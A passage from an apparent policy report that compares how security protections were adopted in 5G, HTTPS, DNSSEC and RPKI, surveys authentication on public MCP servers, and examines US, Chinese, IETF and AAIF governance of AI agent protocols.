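| Integrity of control messages | Compulsory | 3 of 3 | Lapsed at times in 2 of 3 |
| New temporary number after registration | Compulsory | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| New temporary number after an incoming message | Compulsory | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Encryption of control messages on the radio link | Optional | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Encryption of control messages to the core network | Optional | 1 of 3 | Not reported |
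| Encryption of user data | Optional | 1 of 3 | Not reported |
| Integrity of user data | Optional | 0 of 3 | Not reported |
| Concealed identity | Optional | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In Beijing, the operators used optional protections in 5 of 15 possible cases and compulsory ones in 6 of 9. The stricter wording may well have increased use, but the protections also differ in cost, and 24 observations from one city are weak evidence. The wording didn't guarantee compliance, since all three operators broke the rule that a phone's temporary number must change after an incoming message. Keeping the same number makes a phone easier to track.

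These measurements show no clear divide between Chinese and Western practice. The Beijing operators encrypted control messages on the radio link but did not conceal subscriber identities, while the Spanish operator concealed identities but did not encrypt those messages. None of the Beijing operators used ZUC, an optional Chinese cipher in 5G, although China's industry ministry had pushed it for 4G. They used AES and the Swedish-designed SNOW 3G instead. The Samsung phone used in the test may not have offered ZUC, so a Chinese phone might have produced a different result.

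Later measurements are more encouraging about North America. For *Fact-Checking 5G Security* (2025), Lasierra, Ludant and colleagues recorded signals in cities in Spain, Germany, France, Canada and the United States. The North American networks complied almost completely with the 5G security standards, and the European networks complied less. An advisory council to the FCC had recommended in 2021 that US operators conceal subscribers' identities except in some emergency calls, which may have improved US compliance. The study also ranked China below North America, but it relied on earlier published results for China, so some of that difference may be due to when the measurements were made.

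In most of these studies, the type of network matters more than the country. *European 5G Security in the Wild* (2023) counted more than 176 commercial 5G networks at the end of 2021, and only 22 were standalone. Operators of the others could not offer concealed identity, because those networks used a 4G core, which doesn't support it.

The newest field test, *5G-Shark* (Lasierra, Garcia-Aviles and colleagues, 2026), found the same problem. It used a fake base station to test the researchers' own devices on three operators' networks. All six devices revealed their permanent numbers on every non-standalone network. Only three could join the two commercial standalone networks, where they concealed these numbers, except for one phone with a SIM card from 2010. The other three had worked on a standalone network in the laboratory but did not support the operators' frequencies. Those devices therefore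 got no protection, even though they supported it and the operators had switched it on.

Concealing the permanent number doesn't always prevent tracking, either. On one of the standalone networks, the temporary numbers rose in such small steps that an observer could link 96 percent of a phone's consecutive registrations. On another operator's less modern, non-standalone network, which chose the numbers at random, an observer could link only 7 percent.

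Recording a phone's messages can show which protections a network uses and which rules it breaks, but not whether an operator chose a setting or kept its supplier's default. It reveals even less about why 3GPP made a protection optional. Nie and colleagues recommended making the use of concealed identity and integrity protection for user data compulsory. Four years later, Bartock and colleagues still described concealed identity as optional.

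### Why HTTPS spread and DNSSEC did not

HTTPS went mostly unused for well over a decade. According to Bucknall and colleagues, early use was mainly for financial transactions, because the payment card industry required it. To adopt it, other websites had to buy a certificate and get through a difficult installation, and they lost little by going without. As late as 2017, most smaller sites did not support HTTPS. Rivalry between states had very little to do with this slow adoption.

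The share of pages loaded over HTTPS in Chrome then rose quickly, from less than half in 2015 to about 95 percent around 2020, and has stayed near that level, according to Google. Because people spend most of their time on a few large sites, this share of page visits is higher than the share of websites that use HTTPS.

The three causes that Bucknall and colleagues identify worked in different ways. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit, began issuing free certificates to the public in late 2015 and automated most of the work of switching to HTTPS. Chrome began labelling some unencrypted pages "not secure" in January 2017, and all of them in July 2018, which gave website owners reason to worry that visitors would leave. The US government told its agencies in 2015 to move their public sites to HTTPS by the end of 2016. Federal sites are a tiny part of the web, so the mandate probably did less than the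 other two, but all three came within about three years and their effects can't be separated using adoption counts.

DNSSEC adds signatures to the directory that turns a website's name into a numerical address, so computers can detect forged answers. The current version dates from 2005, and Bucknall and colleagues report that adoption was still below 10% in October 2026. A domain owner gains little from signing unless other people's computers check the signature, and there is little reason to check while so few owners sign. Users see no warning when a signature is missing. Signed agent cards in A2A could easily have the same problem, because a traveller won't notice that a hotel agent's card is unsigned unless the assistant says so.

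Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) lets the holder of a block of internet addresses sign a statement of which network may announce routes to that block. Other networks can then check announcements against these statements and reject false ones, which is called route-origin validation. In 2024, about 50 percent of routes had a signed statement. That figure probably overstates how much protection people have, because it doesn't measure whether networks check the statements. The share of networks that reject false routes is harder to measure from outside.

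These counts are useful for tracking adoption over many years, which the 5G tests cannot do, but they don't measure motives. The IETF could not have forced website owners to use HTTPS anyway, since it has no power to punish anyone who ignores a standard.

### Public MCP servers

Surveys of public MCP servers have found anywhere from none to all of them open to strangers. Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen* describes an early scan by the security company Knostic. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) covers far more servers. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports scans from July 2026, and *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) compares servers on Smithery, a hosting platform, with servers hosted elsewhere.

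| Survey | How it found servers | Servers checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldberg | Shodan, a search engine for connected devices | 119 of 1,862 | All listed their tools without authentication |
| Zhou and colleagues | Shodan and a similar engine, FOFA, then a test connection | 7,973 | 40.55% exposed tools without authentication |
| *Exposed by Design* | Eleven public sources, including software registries | 414 of about 640 | 380 (92%) had "authentication deficiencies" |
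| *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* | Servers on Smithery and elsewhere | Apparently about 20 outside Smithery | None open on Smithery, 35% open elsewhere |

The difference between 100 and 41 percent in the first two rows can't be read as a decline. The surveys used different search methods, and users who haven't logged in can sometimes see a server's tools without being able to run them. The 92 percent is not comparable either, because it seems to include servers that lack OAuth, the login method in MCP's specification, but require another credential.

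The most useful figure comes from Zhou and colleagues, who started with 28,715 possible addresses and kept the 7,973 that answered an MCP greeting correctly. Two researchers then reviewed a random 100 of these and found one mistake. Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 had no authentication, 2,428 used OAuth and 2,312 used a fixed key or token.

The 41 percent is a share of servers, not of users or sensitive data. Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled at random were tests or demonstrations. A server that only gives out weather forecasts may not need a login. But one open server, which a company had meant for internal use, let anyone who connected get more than 5,000 customer records, with names, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

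Public scans also miss most of what companies run privately. According to Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet*, developers generally intend MCP servers for a user's own machine or a trusted network, where a missing login matters less. The servers that scans do find can change quickly. In *Exposed by Design*, 193 of the 464 servers in one scan had disappeared three days later, so two surveys a month apart may cover largely different servers.

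The Smithery result is about as close as this evidence gets to a test of defaults. Smithery puts a login in front of every server it hosts, so developers don't have to decide, and none of the servers were open. The comparison group is tiny, since the 35 percent seems to represent only seven open servers, and developers who choose Smithery may be more careful in general. But developers' carelessness matters little when the platform applies the rule to everyone, and defaults had the same effect on a much larger scale when web hosts began installing free certificates automatically.

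### Where the 96.6 percent comes from

Bucknall and colleagues cite Zhou and colleagues' finding that 96.6 percent of the tested servers with authorization had a flaw in client registration. The figure is correct, but it comes from a small and unusual group of servers.

Before an application can ask a user to log in, the server needs a record of that application, including the address that should receive the login code. Dynamic client registration lets any application create its own record. If the server accepts any address from anyone, an attacker can register their own address, persuade a user to approve the login, and receive the code.

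Of the 2,428 servers with OAuth, 1,118 advertised dynamic registration, and Zhou and colleagues considered only these because they could not automate tests of the others. They then removed 387 duplicates and 316 servers behind strict company access controls, along with servers that failed or could not complete a normal login. Of the remaining 119 servers, 115, or 96.6 percent, had the flaw. That percentage applies only to servers selected for having dynamic registration. The 115 are about 5 percent of all the servers with OAuth, and the companies with strict access controls may well run safer servers.

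The evidence for that group is strong. All 119 servers had at least one flaw. The researchers checked their software's 379 alerts by hand and confirmed 325.

Some of these flaws stem at least partly from the protocol's design. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) criticises open registration because it creates large numbers of anonymous clients with no link to an accountable developer or company. MCP's rules at first recommended dynamic registration, and still allow it for compatibility with older software. A developer could follow the recommendation and end up with a server that trusts unknown clients. The tests are good at finding such errors, but they don't measure how much the people who wrote the protocol are to blame.

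### Comparing losses in use with losses in negotiation

People lost more protection after standards were finished than they did through open contests between rival states. The dispute over Marconi delayed the wider duty to exchange messages between ships by about five years, and distrust of Speck delayed encryption on some cheap phones by months. HTTPS took about seventeen years to become the default on half of the most popular websites, and DNSSEC is still far below that level after twenty-one. Nie and colleagues tested three operators that together served hundreds of millions of 5G subscribers. If the operators' settings in Beijing were typical, none of those subscribers had a concealed identity.

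The secretly weakened ciphers are a closer match. The weakness in GEA-1 removed 24 bits of security for everyone who relied on it, and no operator could restore them by changing a setting. A phone on a network that uses the null scheme is worse off because it has no concealment. But the operator can fix this, and a researcher with a phone and the right software can discover it within days instead of decades.

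A security feature can be missing because negotiators weakened the requirement or because networks don't use it even when it is required, so counting every missing feature as a result of rivalry overstates the damage. If a quarrel between two blocs led a committee to make a compulsory feature optional, the Beijing figures suggest that use might fall from two thirds of networks to one third. A survey would then find the feature missing from two thirds of networks, but one third would have lacked it even under the compulsory rule, so the quarrel would explain only half of the gap. The Beijing rates are too rough for a forecast, but any estimate of the damage from rivalry needs to subtract the networks that would have lacked the feature anyway.

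Zhou and colleagues found that 41 percent of public MCP servers required no login, which is a reasonable baseline for agent protocols. Anthropic wrote MCP's first authorization rules, so rivalry between states is unlikely to explain why so many servers are open. If governments later help write a protocol and a similar survey finds a much higher share of its public servers open, their involvement would be worth investigating as a cause. If the share is much lower, it will matter whether the new logins protect users or mainly let a ministry identify who is using the server.

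## The official record: governments and standards bodies on agent protocols

Companies wrote MCP and A2A without waiting for governments, which began to respond in 2026. The United States opened a programme on agent standards, China published its own agent protocol, and engineers from companies in both countries took joint proposals to the IETF. Few of these steps are binding yet, though readers can easily mistake consultations and guidance for rules.

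### The United States

On 17 February 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* makes a largely commercial case for security. Agents can already work for hours on their own, write code and shop, but they are only useful if they can reach other people's systems and data. NIST expects a fragmented market and slow adoption if businesses doubt that agents are reliable or if agents from different makers can't work together. It wants agents to work securely on behalf of their users, and to help with "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier".

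The initiative's first pillar combines industry-led standards with US leadership in international bodies, but the two may not always go together, since a US company can benefit from a standard it writes with Chinese partners. Under the second pillar, NIST will support open-source protocols that outside communities develop and maintain. MCP and A2A are open-source projects that US companies started, so this pillar favours the protocols already in the lead. The third pillar, research on agent security and identity, bears most directly on safety features.

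So far, NIST has mostly gathered input on agent security and identity. Two parts of NIST have asked for comments: CAISI requested information on agent security by 9 March, and the Information Technology Laboratory requested feedback on a concept paper about agent identity and authorization by 2 April. CAISI also planned meetings from April onwards on barriers to adoption in particular sectors. None of this creates a requirement, and NIST has no general power to regulate companies. However, its guidance can bind companies that sell to the government if other agencies write it into their purchasing rules.

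The US government seems to value a safety feature mainly for the sales it makes possible. This priority should favor identity and limits on authority, because a bank is unlikely to let in an agent that it can't identify or restrict. It gives less support to features such as revocation, which mostly protect people who never buy the product. NIST has not ranked the features, so this is an inference from the reasons it gives. Talk of dominance could also make other countries more suspicious of security designs that NIST recommends, and many cryptographers still remember NIST's part in Dual_EC_DRBG.

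### China's agent protocol

China's government has gone further. It issued general guidelines on agents in May, and on 26 June 2026 the Standardization Administration of China (SAC) announced GB/Z 185-2026, seven documents that set out domestic Agent Interconnection Protocols. They cover general architecture, identity codes, identity management, agent description, discovery, interaction between agents and tool use. The series covers the functions of both MCP and A2A and adds a national system of identity codes.

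A Chinese national standard marked GB is compulsory, and one marked GB/T is recommended. GB/Z marks a guiding technical document, which has less force than either, so a company can ignore GB/Z 185 without breaking the law. News reports made it sound more binding. *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) described national standards to regulate agents, with one identity system for all of them. China may well be heading that way, but in June no agent was required to carry an identity code.

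SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026), from a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, reports that SAC plans to test the identity-code documents in pilots, collect feedback, and then turn them into mandatory national standards. At the time of the announcement, SAC had yet to recruit organisations for the pilots. It will also bring forward standards for auditing agents and for trading, but had not made clear whether these would be mandatory. SESEC mentions no plan to make human approval or revocation mandatory.

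Zhu Meina, a deputy director-general at SAC, gave three reasons for the series: agents from different makers can't connect with one another, their identities and actions are hard to trace, and innovation costs too much. There is no international agreement on managing agents' identities, so China is moving to fill the gap. According to Cao, state television added that companies could plug in standard components and launch products sooner. An American official could have given most of these reasons, apart from the emphasis on traceability. Both governments blame fragmentation for slow adoption and think that identity will help. They differ much more over who should choose the mechanism and whether to force companies to use it.

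Under what SAC calls agile standardisation, it issues guidance early in fast-moving fields to build agreement among companies and show them where the limits of compliance will be. If this works, GB/Z 185 will influence products well before any part of it becomes law, because a developer who expects compulsory codes in two years has good reason to build them in now. The documents are therefore likely to have more effect in China than their legal status suggests, although headlines exaggerated their legal force.

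SESEC tells European companies that all agents operating in China may soon need an identifier that follows Chinese standards, and that China will very probably develop its protocols at home and then propose them to ISO, IEC and the ITU. The first conclusion follows closely from SAC's plan. The second is a forecast from an organisation whose job is to alert European industry to such moves, though China did take WAPI to ISO in much the same way. A Chinese mandate is also not necessarily settled, since China suspended its WAPI mandate under foreign pressure.

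The effect on foreign businesses will depend largely on what counts as operating in China. Suppose a traveller in Shanghai uses an AI assistant to book a hotel in Barcelona. If only the traveller's assistant needs a Chinese code, the hotel does not have to change anything. If the hotel's agent needs one too, every foreign business that wants Chinese customers has to register, and the Chinese government gains a record of both foreign and domestic agents. The plan, as SESEC describes it, does not specify which applies. China would normally have to notify the World Trade Organization of a compulsory standard that affects trade, so foreign companies should get some warning.

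### The July initiative

On 17 July, three weeks after SAC's announcement, the Cyberspace Administration of China presented a ten-point initiative at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference. The agency is China's internet regulator, and it addressed the initiative to other countries. The full text is in Xinhua's *智能体互信互联互操作全球合作倡议* (2026), roughly "Global cooperation initiative on trust, connection and interoperability among agents".

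Its second point supports open, non-discriminatory and transparent international standards that many countries help write, and mutual recognition of interfaces and protocols. Other points call for respecting each country's data laws and model of governance, and for giving developing countries funding, training and open-source tools. A government with no say over MCP or A2A could find much of this appealing. The regulator also warned against "one-way export" of rules and values, presumably with the United States in mind, although it named no country.

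The initiative names only one of the five safety features considered here, agent identity. The regulator asks governments to invest in research on it, and wants a security framework that covers an agent's whole life cycle and keeps agents within the limits of safety and human dignity. The mention of identity may not mean much in a short political text, but it is also the feature that SAC chose to make compulsory first.

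Mutual recognition is compatible with compulsory Chinese codes only if China accepts identifiers issued by other countries or companies. Requiring foreign agents to obtain a Chinese code would create the kind of barrier the initiative opposes. The initiative is an invitation that does not change China's domestic plan, and it sets no deadline, names no standards body, and provides no mechanism for resolving this conflict.

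### The ITU, ISO/IEC, 3GPP and the European Union

The formal bodies have been slower, and some of their activity is easy to overrate. The ITU, for instance, has set up a Focus Group on Agentic AI. An ITU focus group studies a subject and lets outsiders take part, but it cannot approve a standard. Its reports go to a regular study group, whose members decide whether to write one. Focus groups are therefore a low-effort way for a government or company to introduce an idea to the ITU, and much weaker evidence of agreement than an approved recommendation.

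Governments set the ITU's overall mandate at a conference every four years, and the 2026 conference was in Doha. Even a much wider mandate would not by itself produce an agent protocol or make companies adopt one, a difficulty that New IP's sponsors also faced.

ISO and IEC share a committee on artificial intelligence, SC 42, in which the American and Chinese national bodies each have one vote. The committee has worked mainly on general matters such as terminology, risk and management, along with a standard for the logs that AI systems keep. Such a standard can list what a log should contain, but a traveller's assistant and a hotel's agent would still need a shared protocol to join their records together.

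3GPP has included AI agents among its use cases for 6G, the next generation of mobile networks. The first complete 6G specifications are not due until near the end of the decade, so they will probably have to fit agent protocols that already exist. 3GPP also writes the interception standards for mobile networks. If operators began issuing agents' identities or carrying their messages as a network service, governments could ask for the same access to that data as they have to calls.

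The European Union has the firmest legal requirements, but they apply to AI systems, not protocols. Under the AI Act, an AI system used for a high-risk purpose, such as screening job applicants, must record events automatically and allow people to oversee and stop it. European standards bodies are writing technical standards for these duties, and a company that follows the official standards is presumed to comply. The standards are so late that in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties. An assistant that books holidays would normally not count as high-risk. The Act could still indirectly encourage safety features in protocols, because a company that must be able to stop its hiring agent will want a protocol that can pass the stop order to other companies' agents.

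### Joint proposals at the IETF

The main proposals at the IETF in 2026 had sponsors from several countries. If rivalry between the United States and China were already dividing the technical work, their companies would probably have sponsored competing proposals instead.

IETF participants usually test interest in a new subject at a "birds of a feather" session (BoF), an open meeting that may or may not aim to create a working group. The March meeting in Shenzhen had a BoF on agents. Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)* (2026) describes it as an attempt to coordinate efforts inside and outside the IETF without forming a working group. A side meeting on agent security that week drew about 40 people in the room and 60 online, according to its IETF minutes. They discussed gaps in existing security standards and how agents from different organisations should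 authenticate each other.

By the Vienna meeting in July, there were three proposals more definite than the earlier ones. DAWN covered how to find agents, agentproto covered how agents sustain long exchanges, and DMSC covered secure collaboration among several agents. The DMSC session was not meant to form a group.

*Agent Communication Protocols* (Krishnan, 2026), the request for the agentproto session, lists nine proponents. Three work for Huawei, two of them at its Canadian subsidiary, one for Alibaba and one for China Mobile. Two work for the American company Cisco and one for Nokia of Finland, and the ninth, Jonathan Rosenberg, gave a personal address. Chinese companies therefore supplied five of the nine, but they had foreign partners this time, whereas Huawei and its Chinese partners had acted alone on New IP. *AI Agent Interoperable Protocol Framework (AIPF)* (Yao, Liu and Krishnan,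 2026), a draft of the technical framework, also has authors from China Mobile, Alibaba Cloud and Cisco.

Industry explains the coalition better than nationality does. Most of its members sell network equipment or run networks, and they would gain business if agents needed new functions from the network. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose products made MCP and A2A popular, had nobody among the nine. Government influence is still possible, particularly at China Mobile, which the Chinese state owns, but Beijing's strategy can't explain why Cisco joined.

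#### What agentproto proposed

The proponents wanted a new "session" layer beneath MCP and A2A. It would keep speech, text, files and tool calls together in one exchange, even if the connection dropped temporarily. Their example was a business traveller who tells an assistant to cancel the hotel but keep the flight. The cancellation has to reach every agent working on the hotel, and arrive before any large file still being sent to them, without affecting the flight. They argued that existing web protocols do not handle this well.

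The draft charter in the IETF's session slides, *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* (2026), touches on all five safety features. An agent with an identity separate from its user's could lose access without locking the user out, have fewer permissions than the user, and have its actions recorded separately. The planned framework would also include a way to ask for confirmation before an agent acts. For most of this, agentproto would depend on two existing working groups, OAuth for authorization and WIMSE for software identity. If it needed a change to their protocols, it could raise the issue, but those groups would decide.

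According to the IETF attendance list, 368 people attended the session; the organisers had expected 200. At the end the chairs asked for shows of hands, and the results are in the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), a draft that one of the chairs compiled with an AI tool from the note-takers' minutes, the chat and the slides.

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
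|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem well understood, solvable and useful to solve? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should a group form, with a charter based on this draft? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Would you write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
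| Would you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

People backed a working group by three to one and rejected its proposed scope by a slightly larger ratio. These results are consistent if most of them wanted a group with a better charter. Neither result is decisive, because the IETF confirms consensus on its mailing lists. Laurent Ciavaglia of Nokia, who had presented part of the proposal, argued afterwards that asking whether the scope was correct was different from asking whether it was complete. His distinction is fair, but the wording probably doesn't explain a margin of 86.

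The last row may matter most for safety. Only 42 people were willing to implement the protocols, fewer than a third as many as would write or review them. One participant pointed out that MCP and A2A already handle sessions and context at scale, and asked why their developers would rebuild them on an IETF layer. Another noted that the next version of MCP would remove sessions altogether. A careful approval or revocation mechanism in the new layer would protect few travellers if the popular protocols never used it. In some sign of cooperation, Dapeng Liu of Alibaba reported that somebody from MCP had proposed a change to the charter.

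#### The dispute over "behavioral security"

The draft charter put "AI agent behavioral security" out of scope, but the full clause excludes less of agent safety than that phrase suggests. Its example of excluded work is preventing a model from hallucinating, and it expressly keeps in scope any user confirmation that limits the harm from a hallucination. For example, the group could have standardised a request for a traveller to confirm a hotel booking before paying, which would give them a chance to notice that the assistant had invented the hotel.

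Altanai Bisht objected to excluding the subject entirely. Bisht did not expect a protocol to solve deepfakes, but wanted it to carry audit signals that would help applications detect misuse such as fake calls. The objection seems right given the charter's own aims. The sponsors wanted agents' actions to be auditable, and a broad exclusion could have given later participants an excuse to reject the signals that auditing needs.

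Other participants raised problems that may prove harder. Stephen Farrell worried that the authorization information agents would pass along was very complicated and that nobody had shown they could handle it safely, and suggested waiting for a working example from elsewhere. Naveed Ihsanullah observed that sessions end and credentials expire, but an auditor may need to know months later who was responsible for an agent. The plan relied on OAuth and WIMSE for identity, but their credentials identify running software, not a lasting owner. Pamela Dingle of Microsoft said that sessions are easy to start but hard to revoke, especially if the agent is no longer reachable.

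Little of the recorded argument was about countries. One participant, Grace Rachmany, cited a geopolitical shift and the growing influence of Chinese and Southeast Asian developers as a reason for the IETF to be able to change course quickly. Another asked the group to use the ITU's work. The technical objections were substantial enough to explain the result, and they would have applied to the same proposal from Cisco alone. Minutes are still a poor guide to motives, because someone who distrusts Huawei can object that the scope is too broad, and the counts do not show how employees of each country's companies voted.

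#### DAWN gets a charter

The DAWN proposal had a similar mixture of supporters. The agenda for its Vienna session, the IETF's *Discovery of Agents, Workloads, and Named entities (DAWN)* (2026), lists speakers from Huawei Canada and China Mobile. *Terminology for the Discovery of Agents, Workloads, and Named Entities (DAWN)* (Farrel, Yao and colleagues, 2026) has authors from a consultancy, China Mobile, Deutsche Telekom and the American company Infoblox.

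Unlike the shows of hands, DAWN led to a formal decision. By 22 October 2026 the IETF had approved a charter for the working group, now called *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026). Its members will specify how a program finds an agent or other AI resource and gets minimal information about it, such as how to reach it and which protocols it uses. Their work will cover discovery on a local network, within an organisation, and between organisations that already have some trust in each other, but not searching the whole internet for agents.

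The charter commits the group to protecting the integrity of all discovery information that the parties exchange, so a traveller's assistant could detect whether somebody had altered the hotel agent's address in transit. But the charter excludes the management of agents' identities and methods for judging whether to trust an agent. The assistant would therefore need another way to check whether the hotel was honest.

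Eric Rescorla, the main author of TLS 1.3, had complained about this narrowness in Vienna, saying in the chat that the group would solve the really easy problem and had no plan for anything difficult (IETF, 2026). But a small group of engineers can finish the work in a narrow charter, and rival sponsors have less to fight over. The narrow scope also leaves identity, the feature that both governments emphasise, out of the IETF's first approved work specifically on finding agents and to other groups.

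The draft charter that the IETF leadership sent out for comment in August expressly excluded registering agents with discovery servers. The approved charter does not mention registration, so it neither requires a register nor clearly rules one out, and the working group may have to return to the question. The August draft also set December 2027 as the target for submitting the protocol for publication. By then MCP will be three years old, and China may already have made its identity codes compulsory.

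Agentproto's status was less clear. In July its IETF page still read "Not chartered yet". The DAWN charter of October names it as a group to coordinate with, which shows that the work was continuing but not that the group had been chartered.

#### Records of who did what

*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026), a separate proposal, covers logging. Agents already leave records in many systems, but those records do not show in a common format what the user asked for, which agents passed the job on, and what authority each had. The proposal would give agents a shared model for audit records and a way to pass the necessary context from one agent to the next. If the couple arrived in Barcelona to find no reservation, their assistant and the hotel could work from compatible records.

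The three proponents included people from Ericsson and Microsoft, but nobody from a Chinese company. Three people are too few to show a division between blocs, especially as SAC is also planning standards for auditing agents. On 6 July, shortly before the Vienna meeting, the IETF declined Kühlewind's request for a session. AUDIT got its session in San Francisco in November instead. The agenda included use cases for ordinary users and for companies, a talk on the difference between logging and auditing, and half an hour of open discussion about the charter.

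Identifying agents was a recurring theme of the San Francisco meeting, according to the identity specialist Heather Flanagan. Flanagan (2026) writes in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that the most compelling reason to identify agents is to work out who is liable when one exceeds its budget or reveals something confidential. But different purposes need different information. A hotel may need to know that an agent is authorized to pay 800 euros but not whose money it is, and knowing which program sent a request helps very little in deciding whether to allow it.

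Flanagan's main worry is privacy. A traveller might ask an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. No single company in the chain needs all of that information. But if every agent keeps the same identifier across services and passes along the user's intent for auditors to trace, someone with enough of the records could piece together all of these details. Flanagan is mostly concerned with companies that track people across services. A government that could demand the same records would learn as much, and compulsory identity codes would make the records easier to match.

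## The consortium record: who decides on MCP and A2A

The IETF's work on agents will protect few travellers unless MCP and A2A use it, and a small group of mostly American companies still controls both protocols.

### From company projects to one foundation

Anthropic ran MCP by itself for most of its first year. Model Context Protocol (2025) describes the formal rules the project adopted in July 2025. Anyone can submit a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP), and the project's maintainers decide whether to accept it. Anthropic gave MCP to the new AAIF on 9 December 2025. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the other two founders also contributed projects. OpenAI gave AGENTS.md, a format for instructing coding agents, and the payments company Block gave the agent goose.

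A2A changed hands more often. Google handed it to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow as co-founders of the project. IBM had released a competing design, the Agent Communication Protocol, in March 2025, a month before A2A came out. In August 2025, IBM merged it into A2A and joined the founders on A2A's steering committee. A2A then joined the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) on 17 August 2026, according to the foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026).

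IBM gave up its own design within five months. In the bargaining models, a company does this when it gains more from a common standard than from owning it. IBM's protocol also had little time to gain users who would resist the change. Governments had no visible part in the merger or in either donation.

### Eight seats

The AAIF's charter caps platinum membership at eight. AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, all American, have held the eight places since the launch. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* lists the platinum tier at $350,000 and marks it "Not Available".

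Each platinum member appoints one person to the Governing Board and another to the Technical Committee. The board controls the budget and reviews new projects, and the committee sets the requirements for those projects. Gold members pay $200,000 each and together elect one board member. Silver members pay between $5,000 and $75,000, depending on their size, and have no board seat. Non-profits, universities and government bodies can join for free as non-voting associates.

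At least 21 companies have become gold members since the launch. At list prices, they pay a total of $4.2 million for one board seat, while the platinum members pay a total of $2.8 million for eight seats.

Bucknall and colleagues compare these rules with those of two other Linux Foundation funds. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) looks after Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers, and the PyTorch Foundation looks after a toolkit for building AI models.

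| Board seats for | AAIF | CNCF | PyTorch Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum members | One each, at most eight members | One each, no cap | One each, no cap |
| Gold members | One in total | One per five members, at most three | One per three members |
| Silver members | None | One per ten members, at most three | One per ten members, at most three |
| Others | None | Two elected developers and the chairs of two technical bodies | One associate member and one from the technical council |

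Under PyTorch's rule, 21 gold members would have seven seats. The CNCF also has a separate advisory board for companies that use its software without selling it. The AAIF has no such board for, say, a hotel chain that relies on A2A to take bookings.

The founders also have a veto, which neither of the other funds has. Anthropic, Block and OpenAI can each block a change to the charter, a new project or a ninth platinum seat for the first three years, which should end in late 2028. A young foundation may need firm control to keep its projects coherent while they grow quickly, but the cap, unlike the veto, has no end date and will remain unless the members vote to change it.

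### Who can change MCP

Two lead maintainers and six core maintainers control the text of MCP, and a platinum seat doesn't give a company a vote on it. The core maintainers meet every two weeks to vote on proposals. The lead maintainers can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove the core maintainers. One lead, David Soria Parra, helped invent MCP at Anthropic. The other, Den Delimarsky, is an Anthropic employee who took the role in April 2026, when Clare Liguori of AWS became a core maintainer (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

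These positions belong to individuals, who keep them if they change jobs. One reason Model Context Protocol gives for this rule is to prevent "capture by any single organization." The rule has not produced much variety, since all eight maintainers work for companies with platinum seats. A lead maintainer also chairs the AAIF's Technical Committee, and a core maintainer co-chairs it.

Only the lead maintainers can propose a change to MCP's governance, and an amendment also needs the votes of two thirds of the core maintainers and the approval of a Linux Foundation company. Bucknall and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the leads' power when they conclude that just two people can decide to make the project more accountable. Still, the leads can prevent any reform by not proposing it, and they can remove the core maintainers who would vote on it. PyTorch's core maintainers can dismiss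 their lead with a large enough majority. At Kubernetes, active contributors elect a seven-member steering committee for two-year terms.

The IETF makes its leaders easier to replace. Most serve for two years, and a petition from 20 regular participants can start a process to remove one early. Participation is still unequal. In the 2010s the most influential tenth of contributors wrote three or four times as many drafts as an equal split would give them, and critics complain that a confrontational style drives away non-profit organisations. But prolific authors have to persuade a working group, whereas MCP's lead maintainers can overrule everyone else in the project.

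Concentrated power could be good for safety, because two people who cared about revocation could add it to MCP much faster than a committee of rivals could agree on it. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and do not accuse anyone of abusing the position. But the same two people could also keep a safety feature out because it would inconvenience their employer.

### Chinese and European members

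Several Chinese companies have joined the AAIF. Huawei and Lenovo became gold members in February 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (2026), and Alibaba followed in August, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026). Huawei joined even though the United States has restricted exports to the company since 2019. European gold members include Adyen, a Dutch payments company, and Infobip, a Croatian messaging company. The French AI developer Mistral and the Slovak security firm ESET are silver members, and the physics laboratory CERN is an associate.

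None of these companies can buy a platinum seat, but the cap also excludes Visa and JPMorgan Chase. The US government has no formal advantage either. TechIntelPro reports that the US Army and two national laboratories joined as associates, which gives them less say than Huawei. Consumer Reports and the Center for Democracy & Technology, two American groups that might speak up for users, are also associates without a vote.

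Chinese companies have adopted A2A on a large scale. Huawei uses it between Celia, its phone assistant, and agents in other companies' apps. Tencent is connecting WeChat to the assistants of Huawei and other phone makers, so that users can ask them to send a message or start a call. The AAIF describes "dual authorization" for these requests, which suggests that Chinese companies want at least some limits on what an assistant can do. An Alibaba employee told the IETF's session on agent protocols in July that the company is deploying MCP (IETF).

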